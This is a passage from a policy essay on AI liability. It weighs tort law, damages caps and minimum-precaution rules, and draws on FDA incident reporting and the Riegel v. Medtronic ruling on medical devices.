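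Tort reform does less damage where such rules exist. Suppose a regulator requires the deployer in the running example to spend at least $7 million a year on precaution. If liability is the deployer's only other incentive and falls by half, the deployer would spend $6.44 million without the rule but must spend $7 million with it. Its accidents rise from two a year to three, instead of four. A minimum of $7.82 million would prevent any increase.

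The United States has no comprehensive AI safety regime that could fill this role, and van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as a stopgap until it has one. They would keep tort law even then, because regulators can fall behind a fast-moving technology or come under the influence of the companies they supervise, while a court can judge each accident on its facts. Companies also have more reason to obey a safety rule if breaking it will count against them in a lawsuit.

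Regulation can change liability as well as replace it. From 1999 to 2019, the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, let some manufacturers report problems to a database that the public could not see, and the database received 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely but hidden ones did not, because lawyers search public reports for cases. A law that made AI companies publish their incidents could therefore raise their expected liability even in a state with strict caps on damages, and a law that kept the reports secret could lower it even in a state without caps.

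Opponents of liability reply that lawsuits also do harm. The R Street Institute argues that uncertain liability leads to "defensive design", delays better products and favours large companies that can afford the lawyers. It also says that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar in the tort system goes to lawyers and administration, while Rubin and Shepherd cite a figure of up to 54%. Either figure is a strong argument that lawsuits are a wasteful way to compensate people, but a weaker argument that they fail to deter companies, because a dollar a company pays to lawyers costs it as much as a dollar it pays to a victim.

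The complaint that liability delays new products has better support. The number of new devices fell by 40% during lawsuits, and implant suppliers withdrew. Delay does the most harm when a product would replace something more dangerous, but it may be an advantage for a model that could cause a catastrophe. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that strict liability could discourage useful products, since a developer pays for the harm its product does but can't charge for all the good it does.

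American medical device law offers a middle course. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims about the design of devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. Lawsuits over these devices then fell relative to lawsuits over other high-risk devices, which had passed only a lighter review and whose makers could still be sued. To gain this protection, makers had to submit evidence of safety to an expert agency. Damages caps and fee limits don't require companies to do so.
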